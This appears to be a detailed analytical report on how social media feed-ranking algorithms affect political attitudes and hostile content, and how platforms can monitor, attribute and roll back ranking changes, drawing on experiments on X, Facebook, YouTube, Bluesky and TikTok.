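Gauthier and colleagues measured attitudes that could outlast a single post. They also tested the effect of starting to use an algorithmic feed, which the Meta project had not done. Their 4,965 participants were active X users in the United States. When the study began in July 2023, 76% had the algorithmic feed, the default, and the rest had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. This was in effect two experiments, because about half of the 1,206 chronological users switched the algorithm on and about half of the 3,759 algorithm users switched it off.

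Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed moved users' opinions to the right. Among those who switched, 25% called the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed, and 41% viewed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, negatively, compared with 33%. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21).

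Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The estimated change was 0.017 standard deviations, and the reported P value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal of the original shift would be −0.12, far outside that range, so a small sample can't explain why none appeared. A combined index of partisanship and affective polarization barely changed, moving by −0.004 when the algorithm was switched on and 0.002 when it was switched off.

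The content of the feeds may explain the asymmetry. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists. It also showed about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, and their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so they continued to see many of the same people.

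This explanation is plausible but not proven. Random assignment within each group supports the findings that switching the algorithmic feed on had an effect and switching it off did not, but it does not make the two groups alike. The people who had chosen a chronological feed were older and more educated, and used X more for hard news. Adjusting for those differences did not remove the asymmetry, but people who go out of their way to control their feed may also react differently to what it shows them.

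Feeds in other countries could shift users in the opposite direction. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), argued that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in this setting happened to be more conservative. Gauthier and colleagues mention that the owner's preferences may matter, but an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought the company.

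### Evidence from Bluesky and YouTube

Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can change the ranking without a browser extension or the company's cooperation. For *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Nature, May 2026), William Brady and colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One imitated the engagement ranking of the large platforms, one was chronological, and one gave less weight to politically extreme users. The engagement feed amplified toxic posts and posts that combined group conflict, moral language and emotion, according to Northwestern University (2026). Brady and colleagues argue that this distorts people's picture of how others talk about politics and inflates their impression of how much the parties dislike each other.

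The experiment was better suited to measuring whether people came to believe that others are hostile than whether they became more hostile themselves. Nature's *Peer Review File* (2026) contains the referees' comments on the original plan. One referee warned that the study could detect effects on attitudes of about 0.10 standard deviations, but that effects in this literature are much smaller. An earlier experiment with 17,635 people had found effects of 0.03 to 0.06, which were among the larger results. Another referee thought it unsurprising that people who see more inflammatory posts report that such posts are common. The plan also called for participants to open new anonymous accounts, which would lack the friends and colleagues who fill an ordinary feed.

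Gauthier and colleagues review research that found little evidence of filter bubbles on YouTube, and Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and outside links. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) reports a field experiment from the 2024 election season in which participants watched about 70 videos by progressive-minded creators, out of almost 1,000 YouTube videos for the median participant. The political balance of their wider viewing did not change significantly. If YouTube's recommendations strongly reinforced whatever people had just watched, that balance would probably have shifted. But the experiment varied the creators people watched, not the ranking, so it gives only indirect evidence about the algorithm. Findings from X may not hold for video services, where people engage mostly by watching rather than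 replying.

### Why the results differ

The experiments changed different things and asked people different questions at different times.

| Study | Change compared | When researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked feed to chronological, Facebook and Instagram | During a three-month change | No significant effect on affective polarization |
| Nyhan and colleagues | A third less content from like-minded sources, Facebook | During a three-month change | No measurable effect on eight attitudes |
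| Milli and colleagues | Ranked tweets against chronological ones | Right after each tweet | 0.17 SD worse feeling about the other side |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to algorithmic, X | After seven weeks | Opinions 0.12 SD to the right, affective polarization unchanged |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic to chronological, X | After seven weeks | No significant change in attitudes |

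The Twitter and Facebook results can both be right, because much of the apparent conflict between them comes from what the researchers measured. A tweet can briefly annoy someone without changing their answers to a survey in December. Measures of polarization can also miss a change of opinion altogether. Nyhan and colleagues scored policy views by how consistent they were with the person's own ideology. If a feed moved everybody 0.12 standard deviations to the right, conservatives would become more consistent and liberals less so, and the average change in an evenly divided sample would be zero. A company that tracks only polarization could therefore miss the kind of shift that Gauthier and colleagues found.

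The Meta experiments also reduced exposure to ranking or to certain content among people who had used ranked feeds for years. If those years had already shaped their views and the accounts they followed, three months would not necessarily undo that. Nyhan and colleagues chose to reduce like-minded content because increasing it seemed ethically riskier, but acknowledge that an increase might have had a larger effect. Gauthier and colleagues see further support in experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, one of which reported lower polarization after a month in 2018. That support is weak for hostility between the parties. Cunningham found that about half of the reported effect came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each side. The two questions about feelings towards the parties showed no significant change.

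Platforms also differ in how much politics they carry. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared with roughly 14% of what Facebook's users saw in the 2020 study and 5% on Instagram. A ranking that made 20% of political posts more hostile would affect about ten posts in every 100 on X, three on Facebook and one on Instagram. The comparison is rough because the studies used different classifiers, but labelling alone is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

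Old results may not describe today's feeds either. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the chronological experiment preceded Instagram's turn towards heavy algorithmic recommendation in response to TikTok. Attitudes may also have been harder to change during the 2020 campaign, when people were hearing about the candidates everywhere else. The campaign can't be the whole explanation, because Stray and colleagues slightly reduced affective polarization in an experiment around the 2024 election, using five algorithms that mostly promoted or added constructive posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) reported that demoting hostile posts on X also reduced it. Both experiments selected posts by their content, which a chronological feed ignores.

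Finally, all these experiments changed individuals' feeds while the rest of the platform stayed the same. When authors change what they post in response to the ranked feed, both groups see those posts, so comparing the groups does not measure the effect. Holdouts have the same limitation. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that studies of individual beliefs therefore miss a gradual change in what is available for everyone to read.

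How much this adds is uncertain. Cunningham roughly estimates that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what the Meta experiments would measure, because they changed each participant's feed for a month and a half, didn't change the feeds of friends and family, and cut exposure to political content by around 15%. An effect of 0.03 standard deviations multiplied by 20 is 0.6, more than half of the rise in American affective polarization since 1978. But the multiplier is a guess, and if the measured effect is zero, the estimated total is also zero.

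Cunningham nevertheless doubts that social media is the main cause. Affective polarization in the United States was rising for two decades before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it rose fastest among the groups least likely to be online. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan material, and many other countries with similar access to social media show no comparable rise. These facts suggest that feeds did not cause most of the long-term trend, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a particular ranking change made polarization worse among a platform's users.

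### What a responder may infer about a new ranking change

If a company raises the weight of replies or comments and someone then reports an increase in hostile posts, the report is plausible and deserves to be taken seriously, because experiments found that engagement ranking amplified such posts on several platforms under different owners. These experiments can't show how much the latest change contributed, because the ones that measured this amplification compared a whole ranking system with a chronological feed. Only the company can measure that, by comparing the new version with the previous one.

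The evidence doesn't justify telling the public or a regulator that the change has made users more polarized. An ordinary adjustment of weights over a few months probably changes average affective polarization by a few hundredths of a standard deviation at most, and perhaps not at all. That estimate comes mainly from American adults during election campaigns. It is a poor guide to a country with recent political violence, or to a change that greatly increases threats against a minority.

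A company that wants to measure the effect needs many more people than most surveys include. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, the number required in each group is approximately

n = 16 × (1 − r²) / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between people's answers before and after the change. Without a survey beforehand, r is zero, and detecting an effect of 0.03 takes nearly 18,000 people per group. If the company surveyed the same people before the release and their answers correlate at 0.8, it needs about 6,400 per group. With 1,000 people per group and no earlier survey, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.13 or more. A finding of "no significant effect" from a survey that size is almost no evidence against effects as small as those ranking changes are likely to have.

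Even a well-measured finding of no effect on attitudes would not settle whether to act. People can reasonably object to a feed full of insults even if it doesn't change their opinion of the other party, and Milli and colleagues found that users valued the political tweets selected by engagement ranking less. A small average effect can also hide an increase in the number of very hostile users. If hostility follows a bell curve and everyone moves up by 0.03 standard deviations, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average rises from 2.28% to 2.44%. Among the 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month in late 2020, that would be nearly 400,000 additional people. This calculation assumes that the effect exists and is the same for everyone, which no experiment has established.

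A remedy needs its own test. A chronological feed would have shown Facebook's users in 2020 less uncivil content but more untrustworthy content. The results from X also suggest that restoring an earlier ranking may leave some effects in place, particularly if people have followed new accounts. A company can check this in its logs by comparing the accounts that users began to follow under the new ranking with those chosen by a holdout group that kept the old ranking. If the new ranking has led people to follow more hostile accounts, posts from those accounts will continue to appear after the company restores the old weights.

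## Monitoring a feed after release and tracing a change to its cause

A small test can't reproduce what happens after a full release, when publishers adapt and slow effects build up, so the company needs a monitoring plan. It should write the plan before the release, because people who want to keep a change could otherwise pick whichever measures make it look harmless. The plan must specify what to measure, which users stay on the old version, how big a difference triggers an alert, which countries and languages to check separately, and who must respond.

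### Choosing the measures

Exposure to hostile posts is the quickest thing to measure, because the company already logs what users see. A classifier labels a random sample of those posts, and analysts compare users on the new ranking with users on the old one. They need counts as well as percentages. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) uses a model to forecast how a trend would have continued without a ranking change, and treats the difference between the forecast and the actual trend as the effect. After Facebook's 2018 change, the volume of political content barely changed, but many low-engagement, non-political posts from pages disappeared. If a feed of 100 posts has 20 political ones and loses 20 of the others, the political share rises from 20% to 25% even though the number of political posts stays the same.

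A company can't use a holdout to detect changes in what publishers post, because the holdout's members read the same publishers as everyone else. It needs to measure publishers' behaviour separately. According to *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, pages began producing more political content after Facebook's 2016 change, which the company had intended to favour friends and family. To detect this kind of response, a company can choose a fixed panel of political parties, news outlets and large pages in each country before the release, then count the hostile posts each one publishes every week.

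Surveys can show whether people want what the feed gives them. Stray and colleagues put one question a week, chosen at random from five, into participants' feeds. They also ran longer surveys, which 16,823 people answered at sign-up, 5,700 just before the 2024 election and 3,739 in January. They found no significant differences between the people who left and those who stayed, but a company can't assume the same of its own users. If a nastier feed drives away the users who dislike it most, a survey of the remaining users will look too favourable.

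Attitudes towards the other side are the hardest to monitor, because any effect is probably small and may take months to appear.

| Measure | Where the data come from | When a change might show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | Labelled sample of the logs | Days | Classifier errors, especially in smaller languages |
| Users' opinion of their feed | One question in the feed | Weeks | Few people answer |
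| Publishers' behaviour | Fixed panel of accounts | Weeks to months | News events also change what they post |
| Attitudes | Repeated surveys | Months | Needs very large samples |

### Twitter's holdout

When Twitter introduced its ranked home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users worldwide on the chronological one. Four years later, this holdout group still had nearly two million daily active accounts. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared it with a sample of 4% of users who had the ranked timeline. They counted how many people in each group encountered tweets between 1 April and 15 August 2020 from 3,634 accounts belonging to legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. A tweet counted as encountered if at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second.

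They calculated amplification as

amplification = (share of ranked group reached / share of holdout reached − 1) × 100%

Suppose the holdout contains 100,000 British users, and 5,000 of them (5%) see a Conservative politician's tweet on a given day. The ranked group contains 400,000 British users, and 55,200 of them (13.8%) see one. Amplification is then 176%, the figure Huszár and colleagues found for the Conservatives. They found 112% for Labour and, in Canada, 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In six of the seven countries, the ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Where far-left and far-right parties had many legislators, the ranking generally amplified them less than moderate parties.

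The advantage of the right disappeared when the researchers looked at politicians one by one, because a party's reach depends on how much its politicians' audiences overlap. If ranking doubles every politician's audience from 100 people to 200, a party whose two politicians always reach the same people also doubles its audience. Another party's two politicians might share the same 100 readers on the chronological feed but reach two separate groups of 200 on the ranked feed. That party's audience quadruples, although neither politician gained more than anyone else. A company should therefore decide in advance whether its alarm will measure amplification of individual accounts or of whole groups.

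The holdout could not show why the ranking favoured these parties. Huszár and colleagues suggest that parties may use Twitter differently, but they did not test this. They also expected interference between the groups to shrink the measured differences, because people in the holdout saw tweets shared by users of the ranked timeline. Twitter had used earlier comparisons between the groups to improve its ranking, so the treatment kept changing, partly because of the experiment's own results.

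More basically, this design cannot isolate the effect of a particular release, because a holdout from 2016 shows the combined effect of everything Twitter did to the ranking up to 2020. To measure a change made in May 2020 separately, the company would have needed a second holdout on the April version. A permanent chronological group is also a poor guide to what would happen if the company switched ranking off, because its members never had the ranked timeline. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, switching X's algorithm off did not reverse the effects of switching it on.

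### How many people a holdout needs

The sample-size formula for attitude surveys assumed two groups of equal size, but a holdout is usually much smaller than the group it is compared with. With the same 80% chance of detection and 5% significance level, and no earlier survey, the smallest detectable effect in standard deviations is

d = 2.8 × √(1/n1 + 1/n2)

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of people who answer in each group. With equal groups and an effect of 0.03, this gives about 17,400 answers per group. The simpler formula, which rounds up, gives nearly 18,000.

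On a service with 100 million users, a 1% holdout has a million members. If 2% of them answer a survey, the company gets 20,000 answers. With another 20,000 from users of the new ranking, it can detect an effect of 0.028 standard deviations. Collecting 80,000 from those users instead lowers this to 0.022, but no number of them can lower it below about 0.020, because the holdout still supplies only 20,000 answers. The only ways to improve much further are to enlarge the holdout, persuade more of its members to answer, or survey the same people before the release.

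The holdout supplies far fewer answers when analysts look at one country. In a country with five million users, it would supply 1,000 answers, enough to detect an effect of about 0.09. In a country with one million, it would supply 200, enough to detect only effects of about 0.20 or larger. Even if the company kept half of the smaller country's users on the old version, the two groups together would supply only 20,000 answers, and the smallest effect the company could detect would be about 0.04.

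In small countries the company will have to rely mainly on exposure, which it can measure for everyone in the holdout. If the hostile share of users' feeds has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, analysts with 10,000 holdout members and a much larger comparison group could detect a difference of 0.28 points, such as a rise from 10 hostile posts per 100 to about 10.3. This assumes the classifier works in the local language, which a speaker of that language should check by labeling a sample of posts by hand.

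Selecting the holdout at random, as Twitter did, makes it comparable with other users, but the 2% who respond to a survey have selected themselves. If the new ranking changes which people respond, the comparison is biased, and a larger sample won't remove that bias.

### Setting alarms and avoiding false ones

An alarm should depend on the size of a difference as well as on its statistical significance. With logs from millions of people, a rise from 10.00 to 10.02 hostile posts per 100 can be statistically significant but too small to matter. The company might start a review when exposure to hostile posts in any country is at least 10% above the holdout's level and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. The 10% threshold is a judgement about how much harm to tolerate, and the company should set it before it knows the results.

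False alarms multiply when a company watches many measures in many countries. Ten measures in 20 countries make 200 comparisons, of which about ten will look significant at the 5% level by chance alone. For example, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* tested whether the age, gender or location an account displayed changed six kinds of exposure on X. Two of the 18 tests were significant, with P values of 0.024 and 0.031.

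Neither result remained significant after the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false findings among those reported. The correction sorts the P values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with twice that, and so on. With 18 tests, the two smallest P values would have had to be below about 0.003 and 0.006, unless a larger P value met its own threshold.

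When the researchers looked at each invented persona separately, 26 of 252 results were significant at the 5% level, about twice the 13 or so expected by chance. Further tests supported the conclusion that X treated some personas differently, but nobody could tell which of the 26 results were real. A company in that position should repeat the measurement on fresh data, because a false alarm has only a one-in-twenty chance of coming up again.

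Dividing the 5% threshold by 200 lowers it to 0.025%, and a study would then need about 2.6 times as many people to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. It is usually better to name a few main measures in advance and use the rest to suggest where to look more closely. Another option is to combine related questions into one index, as Gauthier and colleagues did with their questions on policy and current events, although an index can hide a large change in a single item.

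Each alarm needs a named person who must respond by a set deadline and who can halt the release without permission from the team that built it. In 2018 Facebook received warnings over most of a year from its data scientists, its user surveys and a major publisher. The person responsible should also have someone with local knowledge read the posts that triggered the alarm. A jump in posts labeled "hostile" could reflect incitement before an election or football insults that a classifier mislabeled, and the two call for different responses.

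### What outsiders can observe

Researchers outside the company can't run a holdout, and published code doesn't replace one. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced roughly 615,000 lines of X's 2025 code back from the finished timeline to the components that feed it. They found 13 places where the running system depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders still have to look at actual feeds, even though X has since published weights.

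One way to monitor a feed is to create automated test accounts, known as sock puppets, and record what the platform shows them. The AI-agent audit just mentioned used 1,120 accounts on X in November 2024, with a language model choosing how each persona would react. Polarizing posts made up 14% of the chronological feed and were 32% more common in the algorithmic one. Toxic posts were 39% more common in the algorithmic feed on average, but the increase was 80% for left-leaning accounts, and there was no significant change for right-leaning accounts.

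However, the accounts' instructions encouraged them to like something, follow someone or read replies at least once every five posts, whereas real users react to fewer than one recommended post in a hundred. X may therefore have personalized these feeds faster than it would for a typical new user. All the accounts were also new, and the audit began on election day.

Audits of TikTok show that the method can be fragile. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, spent about nine person-months trying to repeat earlier studies. Two of their accounts behaved identically, yet the hashtags in their feeds were only about 10% similar, compared with 35% in one of the original studies. Without such identical pairs, auditors could mistake ordinary variation for the effect of whatever they changed. The findings also depended on the measure, since a user's location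 had a very large effect on the feed by a strict measure of hashtag similarity but a modest effect by a looser one.

TikTok banned five of the accounts during the audit and 15 more afterwards. When Mosnar and colleagues requested the accounts' records under European privacy law, most of the likes and follows were missing, apparently because the accounts had used the website instead of the app. An audit comparing accounts that liked videos with accounts that didn't might therefore have compared two groups that TikTok's recommender couldn't distinguish.

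A platform can also fail to register the interests a test account is meant to have. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), passively watching partisan videos was not enough to make an account's recommendations political. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching was the strongest signal, but their accounts watched videos about subjects such as food, pets and games, which may explain the difference. An auditor who finds little political content has to check that the platform registered the account's political interest.

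Even a large and consistent difference in recommendations doesn't establish its cause. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) reports 323 experiments in which accounts watched about 394,000 videos. Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than accounts that started with Democratic ones. The ranking could produce this gap, but so could differences in the videos available or in how other people reacted to them.

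Data from real users avoid the problem of artificial behaviour. In data donation, people download their own records from a platform and pass them to researchers. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) reviews evidence that people who trust researchers are more willing to donate and more likely to complete the donation, and that TikTok users complete it less often than users of YouTube, Facebook or Instagram. Differences found between platforms could therefore partly reflect who donated. The records may also include private conversations with people who never agreed to take part.

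Browser extensions record posts as they appear on the screen. The Markup, a news organization, monitored Facebook's feed in a similar way with a panel of volunteers. But most participants won't install such a tool, even for extra money. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 599 of the 4,965 people who finished (about 12%) were running the extension at the end, and it recorded their feeds only on desktop computers.

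A standing panel of users or test accounts is much more useful than a study that begins after a scandal, because the panel records what the feed showed before the release. Without those records, researchers can compare today's algorithmic feed with today's chronological one, but not with last month's algorithmic feed.

### Separating the algorithm from users' choices

Once an alarm has survived these checks, the company needs to know which part of the release caused it. The most direct method is to switch single changes off for random groups of users. Suppose a release raised the weight of replies and also let in more posts from strangers. Four groups can cover every combination, with invented results in hostile posts per 100:

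| | Old reply weight | New reply weight |
|---|---|---|
| Old share of strangers' posts | 16 | 18 |
| New share of strangers' posts | 17 | 20 |

The new reply weight alone adds 2 hostile posts and the strangers' posts alone add 1, but together they add 4. The fourth appears because argumentative posts by strangers reach the top only when both changes are in place. Restoring the old reply weight would remove 3 of the 4 additional posts. If the company had tested each change only separately before release, it would have predicted an increase of 3. The comparison doesn't capture changes publishers have made in response, because all four groups see their posts.

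Users' choices are harder to separate from the ranking, because each shapes the other. Someone who watches extreme videos gets more of them, and their viewing history alone can't show whether they would have looked for those videos anyway. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the two effects by giving automated accounts the histories of real people (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*).

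They selected 125 viewing histories from a large American panel, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed fixed rules: always take the first recommendation in the sidebar, take a random one from the sidebar, or take a random one from the homepage. The researchers defined the user's preference as

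preference = partisanship of the user's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

If the real person's videos average 0.15 on a scale where zero is neutral, and the bot's average 0.09, the person's preference is the difference, 0.06. A positive number means that the person watched videos that were more partisan than those the recommendations alone would have supplied.

On average, the gap was positive under all three rules. It was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a moderate person's history. Far-right videos almost vanished from their sidebar recommendations after about 30 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90.

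This is good evidence that, in early 2023, YouTube was not moving such viewers further to the right than they went by themselves. It is weaker evidence that their preferences came from somewhere other than YouTube's recommendations, because the real people chose their videos while YouTube was recommending videos to them. The measured "preference" therefore includes whatever those recommendations contributed. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also note that YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019, that their data cover only desktop viewing, and that the bots compressed months of activity into two or three days. The study scored whole channels by political leaning, which does not measure hostility.

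A company could adapt the design to a disputed release by running bots with identical histories on the old and new rankings and having them all follow the same rule. Any consistent difference between the two sets of bots would then come from the ranking.

### Separating the algorithm from the news

Outsiders often have only public numbers, such as views or reactions per post. Break-point analysis looks for dates on which the level or trend of a series of such numbers changed abruptly. A common version, CUSUM (cumulative sum), keeps a running total of each day's difference from the overall average. Suppose an account's posts get 10, 10, 10, 16, 16 and 16 thousand views on six consecutive days. The average is 13, and the running totals are −3, −6, −9, −6, −3 and 0. The total is lowest on the third day, so the estimated break comes right after it.

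The calculation dates a change but doesn't identify its cause. To narrow down the cause, researchers compare the affected accounts with others that should have experienced the same outside events, a method called difference-in-differences. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, which studied posts by 40 American news organizations and 21 other pages, such as shops, restaurants and sports leagues. They found 11 break points in reactions to news between 2016 and early 2025 and matched most of them to elections or to Facebook's announced changes.

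Between 2021 and 2024, when Facebook was deliberately showing less news, reactions per news post fell by 78%, while reactions to the other pages rose by 78%. If reactions to news would otherwise have risen as much, they ended about 88% lower than they would have been (0.22 / 1.78 ≈ 0.12).

Matching a break point to a nearby announcement is weak evidence of its cause. The researchers' list contains 399 policy announcements by Facebook, one every eight days on average, so almost any date has one nearby. One of the largest drops probably began between mid-March and 22 May 2022, but Facebook didn't announce the expansion matched to it until 24 May. Facebook may have started the expansion earlier than it said, or something else may have caused the drop.

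The overall conclusion has better support. News organizations kept posting, visits to their websites held fairly steady, and reactions almost doubled around the time Facebook ended the policy in January 2025. It also helped that Facebook had admitted to the policy Talaga and colleagues were studying.

Researchers suspect that X changed its feed in July 2024, but nobody has admitted to it. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found a break in engagement with Elon Musk's account around 13 July, the day he endorsed Donald Trump. Views of his posts then rose by 138%, compared with 57% for other prominent political accounts. By the same calculation as for Facebook, his posts had about 52% more views than if their views had grown at the same rate as the other accounts'.

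*New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024) also reports a second comparison, between five Republican-leaning and five Democratic-leaning accounts. The Republican-leaning accounts gained about 950,000 more views, but retweets did not differ significantly between the two groups. Extra views without extra retweets would fit a change in ranking, but ten accounts are too few to rule out other explanations.

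Suspicion of X was reasonable. Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his posts in 2023. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter shortly before it became X, found that accounts Musk interacted with appeared in the algorithmic feeds of about four more users per 1,000, after adjusting for other differences between accounts.

But 13 July was also the day a gunman tried to kill Trump. The Pixel Envy blog post *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* pointed out that the working paper didn't mention the shooting, and that its Democratic accounts belonged to politicians while the Republican ones belonged to commentators and Trump's son. The comparison with other accounts can remove the effect of a news event that raised interest in all of them equally, but not the effect of Musk's endorsement, which drew attention to Musk in particular. Graham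 and Andrejevic acknowledge that nobody can know the cause without access to X's internal systems.

A larger study, *Friends as Sensors* (Angermaier, Lasser and colleagues, 2026), compared tweets by randomly chosen users with tweets by the better-connected accounts they retweeted. The quality of the right-leaning news that the well-connected accounts retweeted dropped sharply on 13–16 July. But the same series had three other swings of similar size with no known trigger, so the fact that a swing fell on an important date is weak evidence of what caused it.

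From June to October, views per tweet linking to right-leaning outlets rose about 2.5-fold among the well-connected accounts but stayed flat among the random users. The rise was gradual, at around 1.9% every three days, so it does not look like the result of a single change in July. Angermaier and colleagues could not tell whether the rise came from the algorithm, paid promotion or growing enthusiasm during the campaign.

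X could narrow this down with its own logs. If Musk's posts reached 10% of chronological users and 20% of algorithmic users before 13 July, and 20% and 40% afterwards, then amplification stayed at 100%, and the public's interest would explain the rise. If the later figures were 20% and 60%, then amplification doubled to 200%. That would not prove anyone had altered the code, because a system that predicts engagement will promote an account more when people start reacting to it more, so the company would also have to check its record of changes for that week.

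The platform could then replay the feeds, ranking the same candidate posts with the old and new versions of the recommender. Suppose users saw 16 hostile posts per 100 before a release and 22 after it. If the old version would have shown 21 when ranking the later posts, the change in posts accounts for five of the six additional hostile posts and the new ranking for one. This works best over a few days. Over several months, some of the extra hostile posts may exist because publishers have adapted to the new ranking, and the platform would wrongly attribute them to the news.

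## Rolling back a ranking change and using temporary emergency measures

By the time analysts have traced a rise in hostile posts to one part of a release, publishers may have adapted to the new ranking and users may have followed new accounts. The company therefore often has to respond before it can rule out a false alarm. The obvious response is a rollback, which returns all or part of the system to an earlier version. The company can restore the old ranking for everyone, restore it for one topic or country, or switch off a single signal. It can also keep the release and temporarily demote the posts that cause concern.

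### What a company can undo

| Response | Main advantage | Rough speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollback | Works even if nobody knows which part of the release is to blame | About a day | Loses every improvement in the release |
| Rollback for one topic or country | Leaves other posts or users alone | Hours for a country, longer for a topic | A topic classifier misses some posts |
| Switching off one signal | Keeps the rest of the release | Hours | Achieves little if the signal wasn't the cause |
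| Temporary demotion | Needs no diagnosis | Hours, if a classifier exists | Hides harmless posts too |

These speeds assume that the company has kept the old version ready to run. A full rollback requires restoring both the old weights and saved copies of the models that predict users' reactions, because those models may have since learned from behaviour under the new ranking.

Facebook has limited a rollback by topic. Starting in late 2019, it phased out ranking models that favoured posts it expected people to reshare, but only for posts about politics or social issues. Rosen (2021), Facebook's head of integrity, wrote in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day* that the change was still in place two years later. Limiting a rollback by place is simpler because it requires no judgement about what a post means. TikTok did this when it withdrew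 the TikTok Lite rewards programme from the European Union.

Switching off one signal works well if the company has found the right one. In the earlier example with four test groups, restoring the old reply weight removed three of the four additional hostile posts. Switching off a signal on a guess may achieve nothing. Before the 2020 US election, Twitter stopped using the likes and follows of people a user followed to recommend tweets from strangers. Twitter (2020) found no statistically significant change in the prevalence of misinformation, while many users missed out on new conversations and accounts. Twitter restored the recommendations just over a week after the vote.

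Twitter also temporarily prompted people to add a comment when they shared a tweet. Total sharing fell by 20%, which presumably slowed accurate tweets along with misleading ones. Twitter had hoped for more thoughtful sharing, but 45% of the additional comments were a single word, and Twitter dropped the prompt in December.

Facebook faced a similar trade-off with "deep reshares", posts that reach people through a chain of shares by users they may not know. A company data scientist estimated in 2019 that limiting them would cut political misinformation in links by 25% and in photos by half, according to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook*. Some of Facebook's integrity staff wanted to make the limit permanent, but the company used it only in rare circumstances because it reduced the spread of harmless reshared posts as much as harmful ones.

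Mistaken restrictions are especially harmful during a campaign. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that Meta blamed its automated systems. In Brazil's presidential election the same month, the electoral court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally and then gave it 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither. Meta promised human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts, a limit longer than the entire No Kings suspension.

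Meta had restricted accounts in these cases, which is more drastic than demoting posts. But automated demotion can also affect the wrong people, and it is harder for them to notice. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, complained that the company publishes counts of its actions during elections but no measures of how well they work.

### When to act on an uncertain alarm

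Let p be the probability that the alarm is right. H is the daily harm that a rollback would prevent if it is right, after subtracting any benefits of the release that users would lose. C is the daily cost of a rollback that turns out to be unnecessary. On average, waiting costs pH a day and rolling back costs (1 − p)C, so the company should roll back if

p > C / (C + H)

If H is four times C, the threshold is 20%. A company that requires 95% certainty before rolling back acts as if a day of unnecessary rollback were 19 times as bad as a day of real harm.

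A single statistically significant result may not reach even the 20% threshold. In the earlier example of 200 comparisons at the 5% level, suppose two reflect real problems and the company has an 80% chance of detecting each. It should then expect 1.6 true alarms and 9.9 false ones, so any one alarm has about a 14% chance of being real. If the company repeats the measurement on fresh data and the result is significant again, the probability rises to about 72%.

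Putting numbers on H and C is harder. An A/B test can measure how much engagement a rollback loses, but nobody can measure hostility in the same units, so a team defending its release can easily undervalue H. When the company sets its alarm thresholds before the release, it should also agree on how much engagement it will give up for a given reduction in hostility. It can set this ratio higher for a country with recent political violence.

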